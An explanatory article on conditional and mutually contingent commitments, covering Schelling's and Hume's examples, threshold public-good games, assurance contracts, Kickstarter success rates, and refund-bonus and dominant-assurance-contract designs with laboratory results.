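# Conditional and mutually contingent commitments implemented in code

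## What a mutually contingent commitment is

A mutually contingent commitment binds one party only if others bind themselves too, as in "I pay if you pay" or "I cooperate if you cooperate". Many contracts and treaties work this way, and economists and computer scientists also study versions that a computer program carries out. Such commitments are useful when, for example, two neighbours want a wall between their gardens. The wall costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of them, so neither would build it alone, but each would happily pay half. Neither will pay first, though, because whoever does risks paying for the whole wall. Once one neighbour has given the builder a non-refundable $500, that neighbour would rather spend another $500 than go without a wall worth $800, so the other can wait.

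Suppose instead that each neighbour signs a paper instructing a bank to send the builder $500 if and only if the other has signed an identical paper. This way, neither has to go first or risk paying alone.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling used the same sums for a drainage ditch behind two houses. He noted that economists usually assume the neighbours will get together and have it dug. Much of his essay is about whether and how people can bind themselves, which that assumption leaves out.

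### Promises and commitments

The ordinary remedy is a promise. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the philosopher David Hume imagined two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain from working together on both days. But they have no affection for each other, and the one who helps today has no reason to expect help tomorrow, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. Hume thought people invented promises for cases like this. Whoever makes a promise "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. This penalty is heavy for farmers who will need each other every autumn but light for strangers who deal only once, and a large enough gain from cheating will outweigh it even among neighbours.

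A commitment, in the stricter sense, constrains what a party will do later, even if that party would by then prefer something else. It can remove options altogether, like an army burning its boats, or it can attach a penalty to them. (Schelling used the word more loosely and counted promises as commitments made to the other side of a bargain.)

Schelling's main example is a man who wants to buy a house. It is worth $20,000 to him, the seller knows this, and he would like to pay $16,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he came up with this idea in graduate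 school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself.

The bet works only if the seller can see it and believes it will hold. A commitment is *credible* when others believe the party will follow through.

### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Two games are enough to show most of what conditional commitments can do.

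In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. These are one player's payoffs, and the other player's are symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

An ordinary trade fits the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma better than the story of two suspects that gave it its name. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each gains 2. If only one hands over a cap, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Hume's farmers are in the same position if the helper loses 1 by giving a day's help and the other farmer gains 3.

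A *best response* is an action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. If Rose hands over her cap, Bill's best response is to keep his, since 3 is more than 2. If she keeps hers, his best response is the same, since 0 is more than −1. Defecting is therefore *strictly dominant*, meaning it has a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does. If the −1 in the table were a 0, defecting would only tie with cooperating against a defector, so it would be *weakly dominant*, meaning never worse and sometimes better.

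A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing their action alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, because both players' payoffs would rise from 0 to 2. But neither player can bring this about alone, and if both were cooperating, each would gain by defecting.

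A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to if he or she responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the worst Rose can do to Bill is defect, and his best response to that gives him 0. No Nash equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, since a player getting less could do better by changing strategy.

The other game is the threshold public good. A project goes ahead if at least *k* of *n* people contribute, and each contribution costs *c*. If the project goes ahead, all *n* people receive a benefit worth *v*, whether or not they contributed. Assume that *v* is larger than *c*, that *k* is at least 2, and that in the basic game contributors get no refund if the project fails.

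| | Fewer than *k* − 1 others contribute | Exactly *k* − 1 others contribute | *k* or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | −*c* | *v* − *c* | *v* − *c* |
| Player does not | 0 | 0 | *v* |

The wall is the smallest case, with *n* = *k* = 2, *c* = $500 and *v* = $800. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a larger example, in which all 25 voters in an electorate support a proposal that needs 13 votes to pass. Voting is a nuisance, so each supporter would rather the others did it.

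Neither action is dominant. Contributing is the best response only in the middle column, where the player is *pivotal*, meaning that their contribution decides whether the project reaches its threshold. A supporter does best to vote if exactly 12 others will, and to stay at home otherwise.

If no player randomises, the game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes, and a lone contributor would lose *c*. In the other, exactly *k* people contribute. Each of them is pivotal and would get 0 instead of *v* − *c* by withdrawing, while anyone who joined them would lose *c* without gaining anything. Everybody prefers any equilibrium of the second kind to the first. But there are 5,200,300 of these, one for each group of 13 that the 25 supporters can form, and every supporter would rather be among the 12 who don't contribute. The minmax payoff is again 0, since a person does best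 to refuse when everyone else refuses.

Cooperation is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the threshold game both cooperation and failure to reach the threshold are equilibria.

### Making a commitment conditional

An unconditional commitment does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Rose commits to handing over her cap whatever Bill does, he gets 2 by swapping and 3 by keeping his own, so he keeps it and she is left with −1. If she instead commits to handing over her cap if and only if Bill hands over his, he gets 2 by swapping and 0 by keeping his own, so he swaps. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among people and machines, uses this example to show what a condition adds to a commitment.

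Rose can follow her rule only if she sees what Bill does before she acts. In 1956, Schelling analysed a game with the structure now called the Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that when both players move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

A *conditional commitment* is a binding rule that sets what a party will do based on what others commit to. A shop makes one when it advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor's advertised price. Anyone who signs an ordinary contract also makes one, because each side's duty to honour it depends on the other side having signed. Both examples come from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010). Other writers make the rule depend on what others do instead. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) starts from the sentence "I go on vacation if you go" and defines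 a conditional strategy as a function from the other players' actions to one's own. This definition is closer to everyday speech, but two such rules can depend on each other in a circle and fail to determine what either party does.

In a *mutually contingent commitment*, each party binds itself on the condition that the others do too. The neighbours' two papers are the simplest example, and they change the game the neighbours face. If the other neighbour does not sign, signing costs nothing and has no effect. If the other does sign, signing yields a wall for $500, a gain of $300, and not signing yields no wall, so signing is weakly dominant.

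American states are attempting the same thing on a larger scale. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state agrees to give its electoral votes for president to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electoral votes (270) have joined. Until then, members choose their electors as before. According to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026), the compact had 222 votes in November 2026. Five more states, with 61 votes together, will be under full Democratic control in 2027 and could join. The leaders of the state that brings the total to 270 or more would have to want to be the ones who put the compact into effect. All five states are battlegrounds that would lose much of their influence over presidential elections.

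Cooperation among the players in these games may be bad for outsiders. When every shop promises to match the others' prices, none can win customers by cutting its own, and Kalai and colleagues point out that such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all sellers. Conditional commitments can also be threats. Schelling introduced his "conditional choice" with the example of a player who deters another by committing to an act that would hurt them both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, since it can support extortion and brinkmanship as well as trust.

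### What code adds

Schelling thought it remarkable that no simple, universal way of making commitments existed. People could try many methods, but most were ambiguous or only occasionally available. A commitment that depends on a person may also be undone, because someone can usually negotiate with that person. Schelling pointed out this weakness in his own example of a house buyer who makes a bet with a third party. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing.

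Code can improve on this in two ways. Others can read the rule before they bind themselves and work out what it will do in each case, and the author cannot stop the program once it is running. The standard example is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them by rules no single party can change. If a smart contract held the $5,000, the seller of the house would have no one to buy off.

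In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep their own million, and both foresee this. Schelling proposed splitting the gifts into many small instalments, so that neither donor ever risks more than one. A program can make the instalments unnecessary by collecting both sums, forwarding them once it holds the full two million, and otherwise returning what it has received.

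The popular-vote compact has a readable rule, but its execution can be stopped. The Maine Legislature's *Contingent effective date; withdrawal; notification; severability*, the article of the compact that sets the threshold, also lets any member state withdraw. The one restriction is that a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office, which prevents members from leaving around an election. This restriction may not hold, because some legal scholars think the compact could violate the constitutional requirement that Congress consent to compacts between states.

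*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments to source code run into problems when other parties cannot inspect all of the code, or when somebody can modify it after they have looked. If the author can replace a program without others noticing, it gives them little more assurance than a promise.

When code has both properties, two questions remain. The first is whether it can make cooperation an equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it otherwise is not one. The second is whether the parties will reach that equilibrium. The example of the neighbours suggests that this is not guaranteed. If neither signs, neither can gain by signing alone, so not signing is still a Nash equilibrium, although it is hard to see why either would hold back when signing carries no risk. It is much easier to see how 25 voters could fail to settle which 13 of them will vote.

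## Assurance contracts and their equilibria

An assurance contract is a pledge of money that a project's organiser collects only if total pledges reach a target by a deadline. The organiser announces the deadline and the target, which is the amount the project needs. If pledges reach the target, the project goes ahead. If they fall short, everyone who pledged gets a full refund. The neighbours who each signed a paper for the bank had an assurance contract with a target of $1,000.

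The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses this rule. A project's creator chooses a funding goal and a time frame of at most 60 days, and the site charges backers' credit cards only if the project reaches its goal in time (Rholetter, 2020, *Kickstarter*).

### What a refund changes

In the threshold game, each of *n* people can pledge *c*, and everyone receives a benefit of *v* if at least *k* people pledge. Under an assurance contract, each person's payoffs depend on *m*, the number of others who pledge.

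| | *m* is *k* − 2 or less | *m* is *k* − 1 | *m* is *k* or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player pledges | 0 | *v* − *c* | *v* − *c* |
| Player does not | 0 | 0 | *v* |

Only the top left entry differs from the game without refunds, where it was −*c*. If too few others pledge, a player's pledge is now refunded, so pledging doesn't affect their payoff. A player still gains *v* − *c* by pledging if the pledge is pivotal, and loses *c* if the project would be funded without it.

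The refund in an assurance contract removes the fear of wasting money but leaves the temptation to let others pay. Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) illustrates both with a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A person who helps gets −100 if the others stay at home and 900 if they help too. A person who stays at home gets 0 if the others also stay at home and 950 if they help. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up to finish the dike, the −100 becomes 0, but a person still gets more by staying at home while the others build it.

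The fear that others won't contribute can stop a project even when nobody is tempted to free-ride. Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly take advantage of their neighbours' work, but people don't know this about one another. Anyone who expects the others to stay at home will stay at home too, because they don't want to build half a dike. The mayor's promise is enough to get the dike built in this town.

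Tabarrok concludes that the promise is not enough for self-interested townspeople and the dike goes unbuilt, because his table omits the case that makes success possible, in which a player is pivotal. The table has only two columns, one where the others all help and one where none do.

### Which outcomes are equilibria

In a *pure* equilibrium, each person either pledges or doesn't, without randomising. Whether an outcome is a pure equilibrium depends only on the number of pledges.

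With *k* pledges or more, the refund makes no difference. Exactly *k* is still an equilibrium, and more than *k* is not. With *k* − 1, anyone who has not pledged would gain *v* − *c* by pledging, so this is not an equilibrium either. With *k* − 2 or fewer, every outcome is an equilibrium, because no single person can bring the total to *k* and pledging costs nothing.

Without refunds, the project fails in only one equilibrium, where nobody pledges. A lone contributor would withdraw to avoid losing *c*, but has no reason to withdraw if a refund is certain. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, in general, every pure equilibrium of the game without refunds is still an equilibrium with them, and that refunds can add others. With 25 people and a threshold of 13, the project succeeds in 5,200,300 equilibria with or without refunds,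 but refunds increase the number in which it fails from one to 11,576,916.

These counts are not probabilities. The failing equilibria are also weak, because the people in them are indifferent between pledging and not pledging. Anyone would pledge if they saw some chance that their pledge would be pivotal and no chance that it would be superfluous.

### When everyone must pledge

An organiser can remove the temptation to let others pay by setting *k* equal to *n*. The right-hand column of the table then disappears, since there are only *n* − 1 other people. Pledging is now weakly dominant, because it makes no difference to a person's payoff if anyone else holds out and gains them *v* − *c* if everyone else pledges.

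Nobody pledging is still an equilibrium, as it was for the two neighbours, and so is every other outcome in which at least two people hold out. Tabarrok puts the number of equilibria for 25 people at over 33 million, and the project succeeds in only one of them, when everyone pledges. His formula also counts the 25 outcomes in which one person alone holds out, which are not equilibria because that person would rather pledge, but leaving them out hardly changes the total.

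If pledging takes no effort, it can never hurt, so sensible people might be expected to ignore every equilibrium except the one in which everyone pledges. Tabarrok answers this argument by supposing that pledging takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. Pledging is then no longer weakly dominant, and the only pure equilibria are everyone pledging and nobody pledging. Anyone who expects somebody else to stay at home is better off staying at home too, so pessimism is self-fulfilling.

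In a large group, even slight doubt about whether each of the others will pledge can deter a person from pledging. Suppose the project would leave each of 25 people $5 better off after paying, and the walk to pledge costs the equivalent of 50 cents. If each of the other 24 will pledge with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is only 8%. The expected gain from pledging is then 40 cents, which is less than the cost of the walk. Requiring everyone to pledge also means that a single person who forgets, or who doesn't want the project, can block it.

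### When people randomise

If the contract needs pledges from only some of the players, they have to settle who pays. When nothing distinguishes the players, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. Unless they all refuse, this equilibrium must be *mixed*, meaning that each player pledges with some probability. Players are willing to randomise only if pledging and not pledging have the same expected payoff.

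Take three people and a project that needs two pledges of $10 and is worth $15 to each of them. Let each pledge with probability *p*. From one person's point of view, exactly one of the other two pledges with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and pledging then gains $5. Both of the others pledge with probability *p*², and pledging then loses $10. If neither does, it makes no difference. The gains and losses balance when

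5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 10 × *p*²,

which gives *p* = 0.5, apart from the case where nobody ever pledges. All three pledge with probability 1/8 and exactly two with probability 3/8, so the project goes ahead half the time. Each person's expected payoff is $3.75. In a pure equilibrium with two pledges, the two who pay get $5 each and the third gets $15, so all three would be better off if they could agree on who pays, even those who drew the short straw.

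The refund does help here. Without it, a person who pledged would spend $10 for certain and gain $15 from the pledge only if it was pivotal. If all three pledged with the same probability, that would happen at most half the time, so the only equilibrium in which they behaved alike would be the one where nobody pledged. More generally, Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that each mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

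Larger groups succeed less often, even if the threshold stays at two thirds of the group. By the same calculation, if four of six people must pledge, each pledges with probability 0.46 and the project goes ahead 27% of the time. If eight of twelve must pledge, it goes ahead only 9% of the time.

### Pledges of any size

Many fundraisers let contributors choose how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed this version of the game and reached a more hopeful result. In one of their examples, a good (say, a streetlight) costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people.

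Any two pledges that add up to exactly 1 are an equilibrium, provided neither is above 0.6. A larger pledge would waste money, and even a slightly smaller one would leave the street dark, so both people are pivotal. Two pledges of zero are also an equilibrium, because either person would have to pay the full 1 to change anything.

Bagnoli and Lipman argue that the failing equilibria depend on implausible behaviour. A pledge of 0.6 or more is weakly dominated, because it leaves nothing to gain even if the light goes up. If both people know this, each can expect the other to pledge less than 0.6. A pledge of 0.4 or less then cannot complete the sum, while a pledge of 0.5 might, and it costs nothing if the total falls short. So both pledge more than 0.4. If two such pledges total less than 1, either person can profit by raising their own pledge to cover the shortfall, because it would still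 be below 0.6.

The equilibrium refinement removes weakly dominated pledges and then keeps only equilibria that withstand a small chance of mistakes by the other players. Both steps matter. Without the first, people could also pledge dominated amounts by mistake, and if the most likely mistake were to pay the full 1, pledging nothing would be a sound response.

The theorem is that every equilibrium that passes this test provides the good whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs. The pledges exactly cover the cost, and nobody pays more than the good is worth to them. Any such division of the cost can result, so the two people might pay 0.45 and 0.55, or the reverse.

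This holds only if the organiser refunds pledges when the total falls short, everybody knows what the good is worth to everybody else, and each person settles on a single amount. If people randomise, the contract can fail. For example, two people might each pledge 0.45 with probability 2/3 and 0.55 with probability 1/3. Neither can do better with any other pledge, yet with probability 4/9 both pledge 0.45 and the street stays dark.

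The good must also come in one size. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so they should build both. But if the organiser builds as many lights as the pledges will buy, funding both requires at least one person to pledge 1 or more. That person can cut the pledge by 1 and lose only the second light, worth 0.7. To avoid this, Bagnoli and Lipman have people contribute in rounds, one light at a time, so that a small cut again has a large effect. Even then, they need a stricter test to rule out the failing equilibria.

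On a crowdfunding site, few of these conditions hold. Many projects compete for the same backers, and Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, point out that Bagnoli and Lipman's argument against the failing equilibria works for a single project but not for several. Backers also don't know one another's valuations. Bagnoli and Lipman accept that this uncertainty may lead backers to pledge too little, as they weigh a smaller payment against a lower chance of success. But they show that a small amount of uncertainty does little damage to the successful equilibria.

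Backers can usually watch the total grow, but the campaign can still fail. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, modelled a campaign in which people with private valuations could pledge at any time before the deadline, and found equilibria with no chance of success alongside others with some chance. If people respond only to the payoffs still at stake, early pledges don't improve the odds, because nobody has spent anything yet. An early pledge brings the target closer, but it also leaves the person who made it with less to gain from pledging more. Early pledges can still matter as a signal if people cooperate only after seeing others do so.

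### Kickstarter's success rate

By October 2018, 36.43% of Kickstarter's projects had reached their goals, according to figures collected by Cason and Zubrickas. A later count, from Kickstarter's *Stats*, gives 41.39%, out of 624,712 projects launched. Both rates cover all projects since the site opened in 2009, so they respond slowly to change. The difference between the two counts implies that about 51% of the projects that ended in between succeeded. By January 2026 the number of funded projects had risen from 257,336 to 292,730, and the updated version of Rholetter's article gives a success rate of 41%.

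Most failed campaigns fall far short of their goals. When Kickstarter's success rate stood at 41.39%, it had counted 364,448 unsuccessful projects, of which 81% had raised a fifth of their goal or less and fewer than 2% had raised more than four fifths. Cason and Zubrickas see the similar pattern in 2018 as strong support for the prediction that campaigns will often get stuck at low contributions.

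The pattern fits that prediction, but it would look much the same if most of the failed projects were not worth their cost to anyone. In that case, failure is efficient and is the only outcome the theory predicts. In a 2021 talk summarised in *Two Novel Mechanisms for Funding and Discovering Public Goods*, Tabarrok listed both bad projects and poor coordination as explanations for failed campaigns.

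Success rates differ by type of project and by creator. In the same Kickstarter count, 67% of comics projects had succeeded but only 23% of technology projects. In *How much do Kickstarter film projects aim to raise?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows studied 47,809 film campaigns from 2009 to 2015 and found that 53% of those seeking under $1,000 succeeded, against 10.9% of those seeking over $50,000. Larger targets may require more people to coordinate, or they may be harder to justify. In *How many filmmakers run multiple crowdfunding campaigns?*, Follows found that among filmmakers who ran a second campaign, 70% of those whose first had succeeded did so again, compared with 33% of those whose first had failed. The gap should be smaller if failure were mostly bad luck in coordinating, although a creator with an established audience may also find coordination easier.

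Selection also matters. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) gives a success rate of close to 80% for its Open Calls, themed rounds in which the site invites projects. That rate could reflect better projects, more attention from backers, or both.

A high rate also doesn't mean that assurance contracts have solved the public-goods problem. Most Kickstarter projects offer backers a reward, often the product itself, and people who don't pledge don't get it. This removes much of the temptation to let others pay. In the threshold game, nobody pledges once the project has enough. But most backers of the Pebble smartwatch were buying a watch, and its makers, who set a goal of $100,000 in 2012, raised more than $10 million, as Rholetter recounts.

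Identifying a coordination failure requires knowing what a failed project was worth to everyone who might have paid for it, but Kickstarter's figures contain only pledges. In the laboratory, experimenters set these values, so they can make every project worth funding and count how many still fail.

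## Refund bonuses and dominant assurance contracts

Cason and colleagues ran 170 laboratory campaigns under an ordinary assurance contract. More than half failed, even though every project was worth at least 50% more than it cost. Refund bonuses are meant to reduce such failures. The organiser promises that if pledges miss the target, everyone who pledged will get their money back plus an extra payment.

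### What the bonus changes

In the threshold game, let *b* be the bonus for each person who pledged. As before, *m* is the number of others who pledge.

| | *m* is *k* − 2 or less | *m* is *k* − 1 | *m* is *k* or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player pledges | *b* | *v* − *c* | *v* − *c* |
| Player does not | 0 | 0 | *v* |

Only the top left entry differs from the ordinary assurance contract, where it was 0. This change removes every pure equilibrium in which the project fails, because in each of them *k* − 2 people or fewer pledged, and anyone else could now collect *b* by pledging too. With 25 people and a threshold of 13, all 11,576,916 failing equilibria disappear, and the 5,200,300 in which exactly 13 people pledge remain.

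In those equilibria the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok, who proposed the idea in 1998, compares it to a guarantee on bank deposits. Depositors who know they will get their money back in a bank run have no reason to start one.

Even a small bonus has this effect, as long as it is worth more than the effort of pledging. In the earlier example, the project needed all 25 people, but they stayed at home because pledging would have gained them only 40 cents each on average, and they valued the effort of the walk at 50 cents. A $1 bonus would raise the average gain to $1.32, so they would go.

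Pledging is strictly dominant only if the project needs everyone to pledge or its organiser can exclude non-payers. If everyone is needed, the right-hand column of the table disappears, and a person who pledges gets either *b* or *v* − *c* instead of nothing. Tabarrok called this a *dominant assurance contract*. If the project needs only some of the group and non-payers can still benefit, a person who expects enough others to pledge does better by refusing, and the bonus does not determine who should pay. If the organiser can exclude non-payers, as with a toll bridge, a person who refuses gets nothing even if the project goes ahead, so pledging is dominant at any threshold.

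A contract that requires everyone to pledge still lets one unwilling person block the project, and the bonus makes this expensive for the organiser. If one of the 25 people refuses because the project is worth less to them than the price, the other 24 will still have pledged, and the organiser will owe each of them a bonus.

If the threshold is lower and people can't agree on who pays, they may randomise. Take again the three people whose project needs two pledges of $10 and is worth $15 to each of them. Each pledges with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)², neither of the other two pledges, and a pledge now earns *b*. The gains and losses from pledging balance when

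*b*(1 − *p*)² + 5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p*².

Without a bonus, *p* was 0.5 and the project went ahead half the time. A bonus of $1 raises *p* to 0.52 and the chance of success to about 53%. A bonus of $5, which is as much as a pledger gains from a successful project, raises them to 0.58 and about 62%, and would cost the organiser $1.55 on average. The bonus makes more difference in a larger group. If four of six people must pledge, the chance of success rises from 27% without a bonus to 37% with $1 and 54% with $5.

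A refund bonus of any size removes the pure-strategy equilibria in which the project fails, but a small bonus has little effect when people randomise.

### Who pays for the bonus

In Tabarrok's model, the money comes from an entrepreneur who hopes to make a profit. The entrepreneur can produce a good at a total cost of *C*, and the good is worth *V* to each of *N* people. Each person can accept or reject a contract under which everyone who accepts pays a price of *S* if at least *K* people accept, and receives *F* if fewer do.

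An entrepreneur who sets *S* above *V* will lose money, because in equilibrium exactly *K* − 1 people accept and collect *F*. The most profitable contract requires everyone to accept (*K* = *N*) and sets *S* just below *V*. Everyone then accepts, and the entrepreneur makes almost *VN* − *C*. In this model, a profit-seeker therefore has reason to fund every project that is worth more to the group than it costs, and no others. *F* can be tiny, since the entrepreneur never pays it.

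The entrepreneur also keeps nearly all of the gain. Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards *C*/*N*, because almost anyone could offer such a contract. People would still need some coordination to choose among the offers. He assumes that courts will enforce the bonus, and points out that lotteries pay prizes after selling the tickets.

The model becomes less favourable when the entrepreneur doesn't know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok lets each value be an independent draw from a distribution that everybody knows, while only the person concerned knows the result. People then accept if their own value is at least some cutoff *V*\*, which depends on the terms of the contract. The entrepreneur's expected profit is

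*V*\**K* × Pr(exactly *K* accept) − *C* × Pr(*K* or more accept).

The first term covers only the case in which exactly *K* people accept. Everyone who accepted is then pivotal, so nobody can free-ride, and people treat the good as they would a private good.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce, so providing it is always worthwhile. The entrepreneur does best with a threshold of about half the group and a cutoff of about 0.5. The contract then succeeds only about half the time.

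The bonus can no longer be tiny either. In a large group, one person's decision hardly affects the outcome, so someone who accepts has a roughly equal chance of paying *S* or receiving *F*. A person at the cutoff must be indifferent between accepting and refusing, so *F* must be about as large as *S*. The entrepreneur has to pay this bonus about half the time.

With 100 people, the good in this example is worth about 50 in total, and the entrepreneur can expect to make about 2. With 10,000 people, it would be worth about 5,000, and the entrepreneur could expect to make about 20. Tabarrok's formula implies that expected profit grows only with the square root of the group's size, although he describes it as proportional to the group's size. The growth is slower because the chance that exactly *K* people accept shrinks as the group grows.

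The online post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives this kind of uncertainty as the main reason such contracts are unlikely to raise much money. An organiser can rarely identify many people who all value a good at more than some minimum amount. The post suggests that advanced AI might do better, by predicting more accurately what others value and by making agents' code open to inspection.

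The results improve a great deal when people's values are similar. In another of Tabarrok's examples, the values of 100 people follow a bell curve centred on 0.5, and nearly all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The entrepreneur does best to require all 100, at a cutoff of 0.243. The contract then succeeds about 90% of the time and brings in about 22 of the 50 that the good is worth. (Tabarrok puts the chance of success at over 99%, but on his figures that is the chance that any one person accepts.)

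### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

Tabarrok's contract asks everyone for the same amount. In 2014 the economist Robertas Zubrickas analysed a version in which people choose how much to pledge and the bonus is a fixed percentage of the pledge.

Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight, which costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people, shows how this works. If the two pledges total less than 1, either person can earn a larger bonus by pledging slightly more, so no failing outcome is an equilibrium. If they total exactly 1, a person who values the light at *v* and has pledged *g* gets *v* − *g*. By cutting the pledge very slightly, that person could make the campaign fail and collect a bonus of almost *rg*, where *r* is the bonus rate. This is not worth doing as long as

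*g* ≤ *v*/(1 + *r*).

Without a bonus, either person might pay anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bonus rate of 10% narrows the range to 0.455 to 0.545, and at 20% each person pays exactly 0.5. If the light were worth 0.9 to one person and 0.3 to the other, a 20% bonus would lead them to pay 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion to what they gain. Unlike Tabarrok's fixed bonus, a proportional one can therefore determine how much each person pays. To set the right rate, the organiser has to know what the light is worth to the two of them together, but not how that value is divided.

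If the bonus rate is above 20%, at least one person would rather see the campaign fail narrowly than succeed. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives the general condition that the total bonus must not exceed the net value of the good. Here the net value is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, or 20% of the cost.

A stranger with no use for a streetlight might also pledge in the hope of a bonus. A larger pledge earns a larger bonus if the campaign fails, but it also counts towards the target, which makes it more likely that the stranger will have to pay for the light.

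### Campaigns in the laboratory

The evidence on refunds without a bonus is mixed. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that promising refunds increased donations when 3,000 households were asked to contribute to a university's capital campaign. In the laboratory experiment *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. But refunds had little room to help in that game, because contributions had some benefit even below the threshold and almost every group reached it.

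The first experiment with refund bonuses was Cason and Zubrickas's 2017 study, which used a static game with no ongoing campaign. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) report in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* that the study found no significant improvement over plain refunds except under some special conditions.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a different design. Groups of five to seven students could buy up to six units of a public good. In one version, if pledges for a unit fell short, anyone who had pledged at least 10 towards it received 10 on top of the refund. Groups bought more units with bonuses than without. According to the theory behind the design, the bonus should be of intermediate size, because it is also the minimum pledge that qualifies for it. If it is too low, everyone can pledge the minimum and still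 not cover the cost. If it is too high, too few people value the good enough to risk having to pay.

The 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues came closer to real crowdfunding. Groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars (50 to the US dollar) for a project. Each student's value for the project was a random number between 20 and 100, which only that student knew. Students could pledge as often as they liked and watch the total rise, but they could not withdraw a pledge. If the total reached 300, everyone in the group received their own value, whether or not they had paid.

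Some projects offered only a refund. Others added a bonus of 20% of a student's pledges, either throughout the campaign or only for pledges in the first minute.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus throughout | 20% bonus in first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 170 | 220 | 230 |
| Reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed campaigns | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Average raised by halfway | 164 | 165 | 234 |
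| Average bonus cost per campaign | – | 21.43 | 12.79 |

Both kinds of bonus increased success significantly. The difference in success between them could easily be chance.

The shortfalls fit the theory that bonuses eliminate the equilibria in which people pledge little. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22% of students pledged nothing, compared with 8% in failed campaigns with either kind of bonus. Students without a bonus also behaved like conditional cooperators, in that they were less likely to pledge in the second minute when others had pledged little in the first.

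In at least 73 of the 87 failed campaigns with a bonus throughout, the total came close enough to 300 that one student could have profited by paying the rest, but nobody did. Overall, 94% of campaigns with a bonus throughout got that close, compared with 65% of those without one. But the median campaign with a bonus throughout got there with only ten seconds left. Each student could still hope that somebody else would pay, and a student who had already pledged 30 would get a bonus of 6 if nobody did.

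Students contributed sooner when the bonus was restricted to the first minute. The median campaign then took 58 seconds to reach the point where one student could complete it, which left a minute to find that student. Reaching that point ten seconds earlier made success about 8% more likely. The students still learned to hold back, and success rates fell over the session in all three conditions.

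The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of bonuses because students always had two projects to choose from, and every project without a bonus ran alongside one with a bonus. Students were more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus, which may have drawn attention away from the other. When Cason and colleagues controlled for the competing project's value and bonus, these usually made no significant difference, but running two projects without bonuses side by side would have given the cleanest comparison. Some of their data also came from the 2019 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, which had already found large gains from bonuses, so the two studies are not fully independent.

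A failed campaign cost the organiser about 54 experimental dollars if the bonus ran throughout, and about 39 if it covered only the first minute. To see whether a bonus could pay for itself, Cason and colleagues assumed that the project really cost 273 and the organiser kept anything a successful campaign raised above that. The average profit per campaign would then be 15.41 without a bonus, 3.09 with a bonus throughout and 16.39 with an early bonus. At a true cost of 250, the figures would be 25.43, 17.00 and 31.79. The early bonus gives the highest profit in both cases, but by amounts within the experiment's margin of error.

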